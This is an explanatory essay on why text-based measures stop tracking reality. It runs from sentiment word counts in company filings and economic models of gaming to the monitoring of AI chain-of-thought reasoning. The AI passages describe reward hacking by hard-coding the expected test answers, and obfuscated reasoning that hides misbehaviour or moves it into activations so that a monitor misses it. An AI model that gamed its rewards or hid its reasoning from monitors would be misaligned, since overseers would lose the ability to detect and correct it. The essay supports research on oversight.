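# Why measures based on text stop tracking reality, from company filings to AI reasoning

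## What a text-derived signal is and how it can fail

Investors, regulators and researchers often use written text to estimate something they cannot observe directly. An investment fund, for example, may run a program that counts negative words such as "loss" and "litigation" in a company's annual report, and treat a high count as a warning about the company's prospects. Programs do much of this reading. Machines accounted for 78% of downloads of US company filings in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, by Cao, Liang and Moon, reports that half of the ten heaviest machine downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Citadel.

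AI developers do something similar with their own systems. A language model is a program that produces text, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described how OpenAI uses one of its models to review finished sessions of its coding agents, which are models that write and run software. The reviewing model checks the agents' reasoning as well as their actions and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers.

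The word count and the verdict on the agent are both text-derived signals, which are measures that someone computes or judges from text to infer something else, called the target. The fund's target is the company's earnings prospects. The monitor is the person or program that checks a model's text or actions for misbehaviour, and its target is what the agent was really doing. The company's managers and the coding agent are the producers of the text, and the fund and the monitor are its readers. Decoupling is a fall in how much the reader can infer about the target from the signal. One cause is gaming, in which the producer changes the text to improve the signal without changing the target. Decoupling also has other causes, and a good deal of gaming can occur with little effect on how informative the signal is.

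### A word count, worked through

Many funds and researchers identify negative words with the LM dictionary, a set of word lists for financial text that Loughran and McDonald published in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011). A program counts how many words in a report appear on the negative list, which has 2,337 entries, and divides by the report's total word count. It ignores grammar and word order. Across 50,115 annual reports from 1994 to 2008, negative words averaged 1.39% of the total, with a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points.

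Counting negative words is a crude measure even when no one is trying to fool it. "Felony" counts as negative even in a sentence about an overturned conviction. An older list from psychology was much worse. Almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative in annual reports were ones like "tax", "cost" and "vice" (as in vice-president), which usually aren't negative there. Even with the better list, Loughran and McDonald found a correlation of only −0.021 between a report's share of negative words and the company's stock return, relative to the market, over the four days from filing. A signal that weak is useful only across thousands of reports, and it would be hard to tell from any single report if it weakened further.

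Suppose a 1,000-word passage contains 20 listed words, so it scores 2%. An editor replaces five of them with unlisted phrases, such as "costs above revenue" for "loss", and trims elsewhere to keep the passage at 1,000 words. The score drops to 1.5%, although the company has the same debts, customers and lawsuits as before. If the whole report changed in proportion, its score would fall from more than one standard deviation above the 1994–2008 average to about a fifth of a standard deviation above it.

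Whether the fund has lost any information depends on whether other companies edit their text too. Suppose a troubled company scores 2% and a sound one 1%. If both lower their scores by half a point, they score 1.5% and 0.5%. The signal's level has shifted, but the gap between the companies is the same, so the fund only has to move its threshold. If only the troubled company edits, and gets down to 1%, the scores are equal and the count no longer separates the two, even though the average score has again fallen by half a point.

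A trend in a signal's average is poor evidence of decoupling. In the 1994–2008 reports, the average share of negative words rose from about 1.1% to about 1.7%. That rise doesn't show whether negative words had become a better or worse guide to which companies were in trouble.

### Where a model's written reasoning comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The model is first trained to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text the model writes before its answer or action. It tends to read like a person's notes.

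On hard problems, a model uses this text to work out its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information inside a transformer flows from earlier layers of computation to later ones, and a late result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. The model can complete shorter chains in its activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to each token. If it writes out such reasoning at all, it does so from a tendency that training could remove.

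Developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward behavior more likely. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built a simple case in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Their model receives a programming exercise together with two tests, and the reward depends only on whether its code passes them. A proper solution passes, but so does code that merely stores the two expected answers. A model that learns this trick is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

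Output supervision rewards only the final answer or action, not the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues see this as the main attraction of reading the reasoning, because the model isn't penalised for writing a plan to cheat there, and may well do so even if training has taught it to keep such things out of its answers. Process supervision scores the reasoning too, perhaps for brevity or for the absence of offensive content. Training may then favour reasoning that reads well whether or not the behaviour improves. The bad outcome is obfuscation, in which the model still misbehaves but its reasoning no longer reveals it. Output supervision does not rule this out entirely, since largely the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, and training pressure on one can affect the other.

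Managers who game a word count in a company report have to know, or at least suspect, that someone is counting. A model doesn't have to know that its text is being measured, because reinforcement learning (RL) makes a way of writing more common if it happens to go with high reward.

### Five ways of failing

The edited passage above is an example of avoidance, where the producer replaces the measured words with others that mean the same thing. Loughran and McDonald wrote that managers who knew which words hurt their stock price would "systematically avoid those words", and they made their list long partly to make this harder. Avoidance makes the word count unreliable, but a person who understands "costs above revenue" can still get the same information from the text.

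Relocation is harder for the reader to deal with because the revealing content has moved somewhere the reader does not see, and better reading of the original text cannot recover it. For example, a committee can settle a quarrel by telephone and then hold a harmonious meeting on the record. Similarly, a model might do its incriminating reasoning in its activations while its chain of thought stays bland. Korbak and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their own proposal.

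Sometimes the producers all converge on the same safe text. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1993 that publishing its interest-rate deliberations might leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed later began publishing transcripts of its rate-setting committee, the FOMC. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) found that less experienced members then used less dissenting language in policy debates, relative to their senior colleagues. Uniform text is hard to interpret because members may have withheld their disagreement or may have come to agree. If they did agree, the transcript would be accurate and the target, their actual views, would have changed.

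Companies can also keep using the same words while the meaning of those words shifts. In *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024) inferred the strength of each word in the LM dictionary from the words around it and tracked this over time. The negative words became less negative in annual reports, compared with the same words in conference calls and financial news. They think managers' strategy is a plausible cause. They also found a change after the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to disclose more about their risks. This could happen without any such strategy, because a warning that every company has to print doesn't help readers tell companies apart.

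The last of the five is easy imitation. Some text is informative because it takes effort or skill to write, and it stops being informative once that effort is unnecessary. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers an AI tool that wrote cover letters to fit a job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that letters became more closely tailored to the posts, while the correlation between tailoring and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, which makes sense because employers could not tell which letters were which. Callbacks reflect employers' decisions and don't measure workers' ability, so the study directly shows only that employers gave less weight to tailoring, presumably because it had become less informative.

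### Why the text alone cannot settle the matter

Two passages that both score 1.5% could be word for word the same, even if one comes from a company that has just won its lawsuits and the other from a company that has hired a careful editor. Comparing each with last year's report would show that the count fell, but not why. A more sophisticated method than the word list, such as asking a language model to judge the tone, catches some of the editor's tricks but has the same problem, because its judgement is also based on the text alone. Detecting decoupling requires comparing the signal with evidence about the target that the producer did not adjust along with the wording.

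For companies, such evidence usually arrives later. Loughran and McDonald compared their word lists with stock returns, unexpected earnings, accounting-fraud lawsuits and admissions of weak internal controls. Some of these checks are more independent of the text than others. A stock's return in the days after filing partly reflects how investors interpreted the report, and if enough funds trade on the word count, the count will keep predicting returns for a while after it has stopped tracking earnings. Fraud lawsuits and the next year's profits are more independent of the text.

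The Federal Reserve accidentally provided an outside check. Staff had taped the rate-setting meetings since the 1970s to help them prepare minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, Greenspan revealed that transcripts had survived. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no outside audience with what they said later. This check works only for the period before the disclosure, because everyone at the meetings has since known about the record, and the transcripts don't show what members now keep to themselves.

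AI developers are in a better position, because they can log what a model does and test the result. The programming exercise of Anwar and colleagues includes a third test that the model never sees. Code that passes the two visible tests but fails the hidden one probably has the answers stored in it, and the experimenters can then check whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the same idea in some of its evaluations, scoring a monitor against properties of the model's output that can be established separately. This works only for misbehaviour that leaves a checkable trace, so it can't be used to check a model's intentions.

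### Faithfulness and monitorability

People who ask whether a model's reasoning text is reliable may be asking about its faithfulness or its monitorability. Faithfulness is how accurately the text describes what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor is shown. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model, so it can be raised by a more capable monitor or by a model whose reasoning is easier to follow.

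Faithfulness is a stricter standard for a text than usefulness as evidence. A model might decide to store the test answers somewhere in its activations, then write a tidy but invented account of how it came to do so. The account would be false as an explanation, but if it mentions the stored answers, a monitor can still raise the alarm. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that a CoT can be useful evidence without faithfully explaining the answer. Similarly, the fund has no interest in how managers arrived at their wording, as long as the wording correlates with the earnings.

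*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither faithfulness nor monitorability guarantees the other. In one experiment, a model looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal pattern associated with its stated reasoning changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This suggests that the pattern affected the answer, though the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Three other models, acting as a jury, then graded the analyses with access to the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. They matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In another task, a monitor succeeded even though the faithfulness of the reasoning was unverified. But a rule that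 used only the final answer did equally well, so this result provides little evidence about the reasoning text itself.

Anwar and colleagues give the relation between text and monitor a mathematical form. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who has already seen X. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from the reasoning, over an ideal monitor with the prompt alone. Then

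$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

If the mutual information is zero, no monitor gains anything from the reasoning. If it is 0.005 (in natural-logarithm units), the gain is at most ten percentage points. A real monitor can gain less than the ideal one for two reasons. It may misunderstand what the reasoning implies about the output, or it may understand the output and still misjudge whether the property is present. The failed jury seems to have misjudged the property, since it had the output and even the reference answer. A monitor's accuracy can therefore fall because of the text or because of the monitor, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

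The text a monitor gets also matters. Some providers release only a summary of the reasoning, and Li and colleagues point out that a summary may leave out hesitations and reversals that would be useful to a monitor, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Their experiments used raw reasoning from openly available models. A good result for a developer's monitor that reads the full text may not hold for a customer's monitor that reads only the summary.

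## What models of incentives predict

Central bankers saw decoupling in monetary statistics in the 1970s. Several central banks had begun to target the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the definition that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted by a central-banking blog, he called this a "throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He also conceded that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened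 the relationships anyway.

Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is a number people try to hit, not the hidden thing a reader wants to learn about.

British banking shows how the pressure could work. The authorities hoped to restrain lending by making banks keep a minimum share of liquid assets, which can quickly be turned into cash. Goodhart (2014) explains in *Competition and Credit Control* that a bank that ran short could use its interest rates to encourage companies to borrow through commercial bills, which counted as liquid, instead of ordinary loans. The ratio would improve, but the companies would still get their money. Goodhart had warned of a similar problem in 1969, when officials were considering controls on loans that banks had promised but not yet made. He said a commitment was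 "such an intangible, nebulous concept" that banks would find too many ways round the rule.

In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that economists used to forecast the effects of government policy. These models assumed that households and firms would behave under a new policy as they had under past ones, but behaviour depends on what people expect the government to do. For example, households may save most of a tax cut that they think is temporary, so data from temporary cuts will mislead a government that is planning a permanent one, even though nobody is cheating. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's point but is somewhat more general, because authorities that have announced a target also want to be seen to meet it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so. An AI developer that reports how rarely its monitor finds misbehaviour could face the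 same temptation.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law now covers several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them, two of which don't require anyone to respond to the measure.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a measure M equals the goal G plus an independent random error, and that G and the error have equal variance. Items with a very high M then tend to have both a high G and a lucky error, so on average their G is only half as far above the mean as their M. The shortfall is greater when the measure is weaker. Loughran and McDonald found a correlation of −0.021 between negative words and returns, so a report whose share of negative words is two standard deviations below average predicts a return only about 0.04 standard deviations above average. A reader who knows the size of the error can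 allow for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as seemingly the easiest to beat.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the relationship between the measure and what it tracks was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Similarly, a company report with almost no negative words might come from a shell company with nothing to report rather than an exceptionally healthy business.

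In causal failure, the person using the measure intervenes and breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. If a regulator banned every word on the LM dictionary's negative list, all reports would score zero and the count would be worthless. In adversarial failure, someone else with different goals breaks the link. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Managers who edit their reports are also an example of adversarial failure.

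The harm from pushing a measure too far depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing too far can be either useless for the goal or harmful to it, and that harm is more likely when the gap has a long-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, very large gaps are rare but not negligible, so the highest scores may come mainly from the gap. The coding model that stores the expected test answers has this kind of gap, because storing them earns full marks for a program that does nothing else.

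Reinforcement learning selects for high reward, so it can produce regressional and extremal failures. The economic models below mostly concern adversarial failures, and their predictions differ on whether the reader must lose information.

### When faking costs more for some than for others

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed, using the example of education, how a signal can stay informative even though everyone would like to send the favourable version. One group of workers has a productivity of 1 and the other 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. For simplicity, Spence assumes that schooling doesn't affect productivity.

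Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the schooling. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. The employers' rule is then accurate, and nobody has a reason to change what they do. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 would have the same result.

A signal can reveal quality if it costs low-quality producers more to send than high-quality ones, which economists call the single-crossing condition. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that under the standard version of this condition there is an equilibrium in which the reader can recover the hidden quality exactly, even if all producers inflate their signals. But *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, by the same two economists, calculates that in a certain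 class of cases signalling uses up a fraction B/(B+S) of the surplus, where B measures how strongly the reward responds to being thought better and S measures how fast the cost advantage grows with quality. If B and S are equal, signalling uses up half the surplus.

Word choice doesn't fit Spence's condition well, because replacing "loss" with "costs above revenue" takes an editor a few seconds whether the company is thriving or nearly bankrupt. Legal risk might make cheerful wording somewhat more dangerous for weak companies, since investors are more likely to sue over a cheerful report if the company then collapses. Freelancer.com's cover-letter tool reduced the difference in effort between good and bad applicants by making tailored letters easy for both to write.

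### When talk is free

If sending a message takes no money or effort and lying carries no penalty, Spence's mechanism doesn't work, but the message may still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. In the model's equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

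Suppose a company's prospects are a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and its manager wants investors to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. Investors can't rely on exact reports. If they believed them, the manager would add 0.1, and if they subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the manager would add 0.2, and so on. But the manager can have reason to tell the truth when reports are limited to broad categories. Suppose "poor" means below 0.3 and "good" means above it, so that investors estimate 0.15 on hearing "poor" and 0.65 on hearing "good". A manager whose true figure is 0.2 wants investors to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so reports "poor" despite wanting to exaggerate. The boundary is at 0.3 because a manager with that figure wants investors to believe 0.4, which is midway between the two estimates.

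This two-word vocabulary gives investors about 63% of the manager's information, measured as the share of variance explained. If the manager wants to exaggerate by only 0.05, the manager can credibly report three ranges, and the share rises to about 81%. At 0.25 or more, no report is credible and the share is zero. These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the manager's reports carry no information and investors ignore them. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested the general prediction in the laboratory and found that messages became less informative as the two sides' preferences diverged.

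*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach, in which the sender can say anything without penalty, with models of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Real text usually falls somewhere between the two. An audited profit figure is close to the verifiable case, while the tone of the paragraph around it is much closer to Crawford and Sobel's.

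### Muddled information

Spence's workers differ only in productivity, which also determines how burdensome schooling is for them. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik let people differ in both their natural action and their gaming ability. The natural action is what a person would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. Gaming ability determines how easily the person can push the action higher, and it can stand for skill, money to spend on advisers or a lack of scruples. The reader wants to know the natural action but sees only the action the person takes. A high value may come from a high natural action or from high gaming ability, so the single-crossing condition fails.

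In their leading example, a producer with natural action η and gaming ability γ chooses an action x to maximise

$$s\,\hat\eta(x) - \frac{(x-\eta)^2}{\gamma}$$

where s is the stakes and η̂(x) is what the reader concludes from x. Suppose each extra unit of x raises the reader's estimate by β. The producer keeps pushing x upwards until the gain from a little more, sβ, equals the extra cost, 2(x−η)/γ. The result is x = η + (sβ/2)γ, so the amount of gaming rises with the stakes, with the reader's trust in the signal and with the producer's gaming ability.

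In simpler notation, signal = q + k·g, where q is the target, g is gaming ability and k is the strength of the incentive. If q and g are independent, the share of the signal's variance that q explains is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

Suppose Var(q) is 1. If everyone games equally well, Var(g) is 0 and the share is 1 however strong the incentive. Every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change, as when both companies in the earlier word-count example cut their scores by half a point. If Var(g) is 1, the share falls to 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 2, and the rest of the variance reflects gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik's main result, proved under more general conditions, is that as stakes rise, the signal becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. The damage comes from variation in gaming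 among producers, so a large average amount of gaming may do none.

Adding readers can have a similar effect. *Muddled Information* shows that when more people observe an action, those who were already watching may learn less from it, because the person taking it now has more to gain by adjusting it. This plausibly applies to Federal Reserve officials whose remarks reach the public as well as their colleagues, particularly if they have career concerns, meaning they want to look competent to outsiders.

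#### If gaming ability goes with quality

Assuming that q and g are independent is convenient but often implausible. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which would make the correlation negative. Pupils with good schooling may also have better access to test preparation, which would make it positive. When both variances equal 1, q explains the following share of the variance.

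| Strength of incentive (k) | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation 0 | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

In the left-hand column, the signal is useless at k = 2, and with a stronger incentive, high scores would indicate low quality. Company reports may well belong in this column, since a troubled company has more reason to hire a careful editor.

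#### If the reader catches on

The fall to 0.2 also assumes that the incentive doubles. The incentive depends partly on how much the reader trusts the signal, because there is little point in gaming a signal that nobody trusts. In Frankel and Kartik's companion paper, k = mβ, where m captures the stakes and how easy the signal is to manipulate, and β is the weight the reader puts on the signal.

Suppose m = 1, both variances are 1 and there is no correlation. A naive reader studies the signal before anyone games it, finds it perfectly accurate and gives it a weight of 1. Once people start gaming it, the share explained drops to 0.5, and the reader's average squared error is as large as if it had ignored the signal and always guessed the average. A reader who notices the problem and keeps re-estimating will lower the weight, which reduces the gaming. This process can settle with both the weight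 and the share explained at about 0.68. If m is 2 instead, the share explained falls to 0.2 for a naive reader, while for one who adjusts, the weight and the share both settle at 0.5.

A reader who can commit to a rule in advance does even better by giving the signal less weight than the data would justify. With m = 1, the best weight is about 0.59, and the share rises to 0.74. The rule is hard to stick to because, once the text has come in, a higher weight would give a better estimate. A single investment fund among many probably can't stick to it, since its competitors would use the information it ignored.

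#### A case where higher stakes helped

Brazil provides a good test of the assumption that gaming ability is only a nuisance. Many pupils there took a national exam, the ENEM, originally used to rate their schools. From 2009 the federal universities adopted it as their entrance exam, at different times in different states. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a less exposed group. It focuses on pupils who would probably have sat the exam whether or not it counted for admission.

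When the stakes rose, the score gap between private-school and public-school pupils widened by about 10%, which fits the idea that richer families buy more preparation. But the correlation between scores and university outcomes, such as staying on and graduating, also rose, by roughly 10–30%. It rose even among students on the same courses, so high scorers getting into better courses doesn't fully explain the increase. Private-school pupils improved on a broad range of skills, especially those that best predicted success at university.

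The formula can accommodate this if the target changes. A university might care about q + g, because whatever makes pupils good at preparing also makes them good students. With equal variances and no correlation between q and g, scores on an exam with no stakes (k = 0) explain half the variance in that target. At k = 1 they explain all of it, and at k = 2 they still explain 90%. Whether higher stakes make a measure less informative therefore depends on what its reader wants to know. Skill at replacing the word "loss" presumably has little to do with next year's profits, so the Brazilian result is less reassuring for investors than for universities.

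### Setting a rule that people will game

Computer scientists study the problem from the rule designer's side. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into "accept" and "reject". The Contestant sees the rule, knows how much effort it takes to alter each case, and alters those where acceptance is worth the effort. The Jury wants a rule that still gives the right answers after these alterations.

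If manipulating a measure costs everyone the same, raising the cut-off can solve the problem. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose unmanipulated credit score is at least 60. A loan is worth 100 to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs 10, so nobody will buy more than ten points. The bank therefore sets the cut-off at 70. Someone at 61 pays 90 to reach it, while someone at 59 would have to pay 110 and gives up. The bank makes no mistakes, but creditworthy applicants whose unmanipulated scores are below 70 have to pay to qualify.

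If some applicants can buy points for 5 each, they can afford twenty, and the same cut-off lets in people with a true score of 50. Raising it to 80 keeps those people out but also excludes sound applicants who pay the full price. No single cut-off is right for both groups, which is the muddled-information problem again. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) adds that making a classifier harder to game widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged groups have to spend.

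Hardt and his co-authors prove that finding even an approximately best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard) for costs in general. They also show how to get arbitrarily close to the best rule using labelled examples when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change depends on one number for the starting point and another for the end point. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this requirement strong and somewhat unrealistic, because it reduces many features to very few dimensions. Text looks like a particularly poor fit, because an editor can change so many separate things.

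*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes how manipulation affects a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The designer estimates the weights from unmanipulated data, and people who face the formula later adjust their features at a known cost. If that cost rises with the square of the adjustment, each person shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, and each shift raises the prediction by the size of the shift times the weight. The total increase, or bias, is therefore proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With two equally informative features, putting a weight of 1 on one of them produces twice the bias of putting ½ on each.

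Statisticians normally use ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, to stop a formula from fitting chance patterns in the data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that it also suits this kind of gaming. It does not suit cases where costs depend on the percentage by which people change a feature, and for these they derive a different estimation rule that anticipates the manipulation. However, their result concerns bias. If everyone faces the same costs, manipulation raises everyone's prediction by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Frankel and Kartik note that, in most of an earlier version of this analysis, manipulation causes no loss of information once the designer has accounted for it.

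### What the producer has to know

These models assume different amounts of knowledge on the part of the producer. Spence's workers need to know their own costs and what employers pay for schooling. Crawford and Sobel's sender needs to know more, because it must know the truth and anticipate how the receiver will interpret each message. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) study a sender who may not know the truth, which could help us think about a language model that gives reasons for its answer without access to what produced it.

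The Contestant in *Strategic Classification* knows the published rule exactly, and people in Hennessy and Goodhart's model also know the formula they face. Managers had roughly that knowledge after Loughran and McDonald published their word list, but a company facing a fund's private software does not. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) instead models a designer who doesn't know people's true features or costs and has to learn from how they respond to one rule after another.

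In Frankel and Kartik's model, the producer observes the reader's rule and knows how easily it can game that rule, but in one version it needn't know its own natural action. They add that one can also treat the response x = η + mβγ as an assumption about behaviour, without a producer who calculates it. This makes the model easier to apply to reinforcement learning, where training adjusts the response. There, γ would be how readily training finds wording that raises the reward without improving the behaviour. It might vary between models, tasks or kinds of misbehaviour, and a monitor would have trouble wherever it varied a lot.

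### Size and speed

These models don't predict how much information a real signal will lose. If Var(g) = 1, the target still explains 99% of the variance when k = 0.1, a loss nobody would notice, but only 20% when k = 2. Both results are consistent with the theory, which doesn't supply values for k, for the spread of gaming ability or for the correlation between gaming and quality. Frankel and Kartik describe their point as "ultimately qualitative". The Brazilian exam shows that even the direction of the change can be in doubt if the reader values some of what goes into gaming.

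The models also don't predict how quickly people adjust. Most of them compare resting points, at which everybody has finished adjusting. Frankel and Kartik describe a reader who re-estimates the rule, watches behaviour change and re-estimates again, but they don't specify how long each round takes. A company writes one annual report a year and may need several to learn which words hurt its share price, while reinforcement learning can adjust an AI model thousands of times in a single training run.

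## Company filings after investors began reading them by machine

Companies could look up which words hurt their share price once Loughran and McDonald published a list of them in 2011. By then, investment funds were downloading company filings in bulk from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which kept a log of every download. Researchers therefore know when the list became public and which companies' filings were downloaded most by machines. There is good evidence that companies with many machine downloads changed their wording, but it is less clear whether investors lost any information as a result.

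### A word list built for finance

Before 2011, researchers who counted negative words in company reports mostly used the Harvard General Inquirer, a psychological dictionary of general English that sorts words into 77 categories. Most of the words it classes as negative are harmless in annual reports. For example, "liability" in a set of accounts means a debt or other obligation. Cao, Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (2020) that about 4.0% of the words in an average filing were on Harvard's negative list, compared with 1.6% on the LM dictionary's.

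Loughran and McDonald also compiled lists of words about litigation and uncertainty, and of "modal" words that express strong confidence ("always", "must") or weak confidence ("possibly", "could"). They found that investors responded less favourably to reports with more negative, uncertain or modal words. Companies that used many negative or strong modal words were also more likely to report a material weakness in their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep the accounts accurate. Managers therefore had a reason to avoid words on several of the lists, which were public.

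### Funds that traded on the list

Cao and colleagues count an internet address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day. They also include requests marked in the SEC's log as coming from web crawlers. By this definition, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016. This is an upper bound on machine reading, since a fund may download a report without analysing its wording.

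Zeng (2023), in *Textual Analysis of Annual Reports in Hedge Fund Industry*, looked for signs that hedge funds were trading on the wording of company reports. Zeng matched the SEC's logs to records of hedge funds' holdings and found 654 funds that had downloaded filings by machine in at least one quarter. When one of these funds downloaded a company's report, a tone one standard deviation more favourable was associated with an increase of about 2% in the fund's holding that quarter. Most of the effect came from funds selling shares in companies whose reports contained many negative words.

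Zeng found that the bulk-downloading hedge funds traded in line with a report's tone only when they had downloaded that report. There was no such pattern among hedge funds that didn't download in bulk, or among banks and insurers that did. This suggests that the funds weren't simply reacting to the poor financial results that tend to come with gloomy wording, since other investors could read the same results and should have reacted too.

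The timing also points to the LM dictionary. Tone measured with the dictionary had little detectable effect on these funds' trades before 2010 and a much larger effect in 2011 and 2012. Some effect appeared in 2010, probably because Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009. Meanwhile, the funds' trades became less sensitive to Harvard's negative words.

Companies also seem to have adapted in harmless ways that help these readers. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more machine downloads produced filings from which a program could more easily extract tables and numbers. Other downloads, presumably by people, had no such relationship with formatting in the main analysis.

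### Wording before and after 2011

For their main test, Cao and colleagues assembled 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016. The analysis of negative words uses about 158,500, because it leaves out 2011 and requires detailed financial data on each company. They predict a report's machine readership from machine downloads of the same company's reports over roughly the previous year, which the new report's wording can't have influenced.

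Their regression is a difference-in-differences comparison. In simplified form, it is

$$y = \beta_1\,(M \times \text{Post}) + \beta_2\,M + \text{controls}$$

where y is the percentage of words in the report that are on the negative list, M is the logarithm of expected machine downloads, and Post is 1 from 2012 onwards and 0 up to 2010. β₂ measures how wording varied with machine readership before the list came out, and β₁ measures how much that relationship changed afterwards. The controls include the company's size, profitability and recent stock returns. They also include an adjustment for each year, which removes anything that affected all companies equally.

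A one-standard-deviation difference in M corresponds to nearly six times as many machine downloads. The table shows the change after 2011 associated with that difference, in percentage points of all words.

| Negative words counted | Comparing companies in the same industry | Comparing each company with itself over time |
|---|---|---|
| LM dictionary | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Harvard list | +0.02 (not statistically significant) | +0.05 |

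The share of LM words falls by 9 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or roughly one word in every thousand. This is about 5% of the average share. No reader would notice the change in a single report, but a program that ranks thousands of companies might rank some of them differently.

The Harvard list serves as a placebo. It had been available for many years and nothing happened to it in 2011, so if heavily read companies had simply become more cheerful, both counts should have dropped, but only the LM count did. In a June 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues suggest that Harvard words became slightly more common because managers were replacing LM words with synonyms from the older list, which would mean they were avoiding the LM list.

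A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel if the event had not happened. No one can observe that directly, so Cao and colleagues checked whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. They compared the LM count minus the Harvard count in the third of filings with the most expected machine downloads and the third with the fewest. The two groups moved together until 2010 and separated after 2011. They stayed together even through the 2008 financial crisis, so a difference in how they write about hard times probably doesn't explain the later split.

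Cao and colleagues think the paper's publication date is unlikely to have coincided with a change that was coming anyway, because finance papers typically take about three years to get published and the delay varies a lot. The paper circulated before publication, which complicates the timing, but any companies that responded in 2009 or 2010 would have made the measured change after 2011 smaller.

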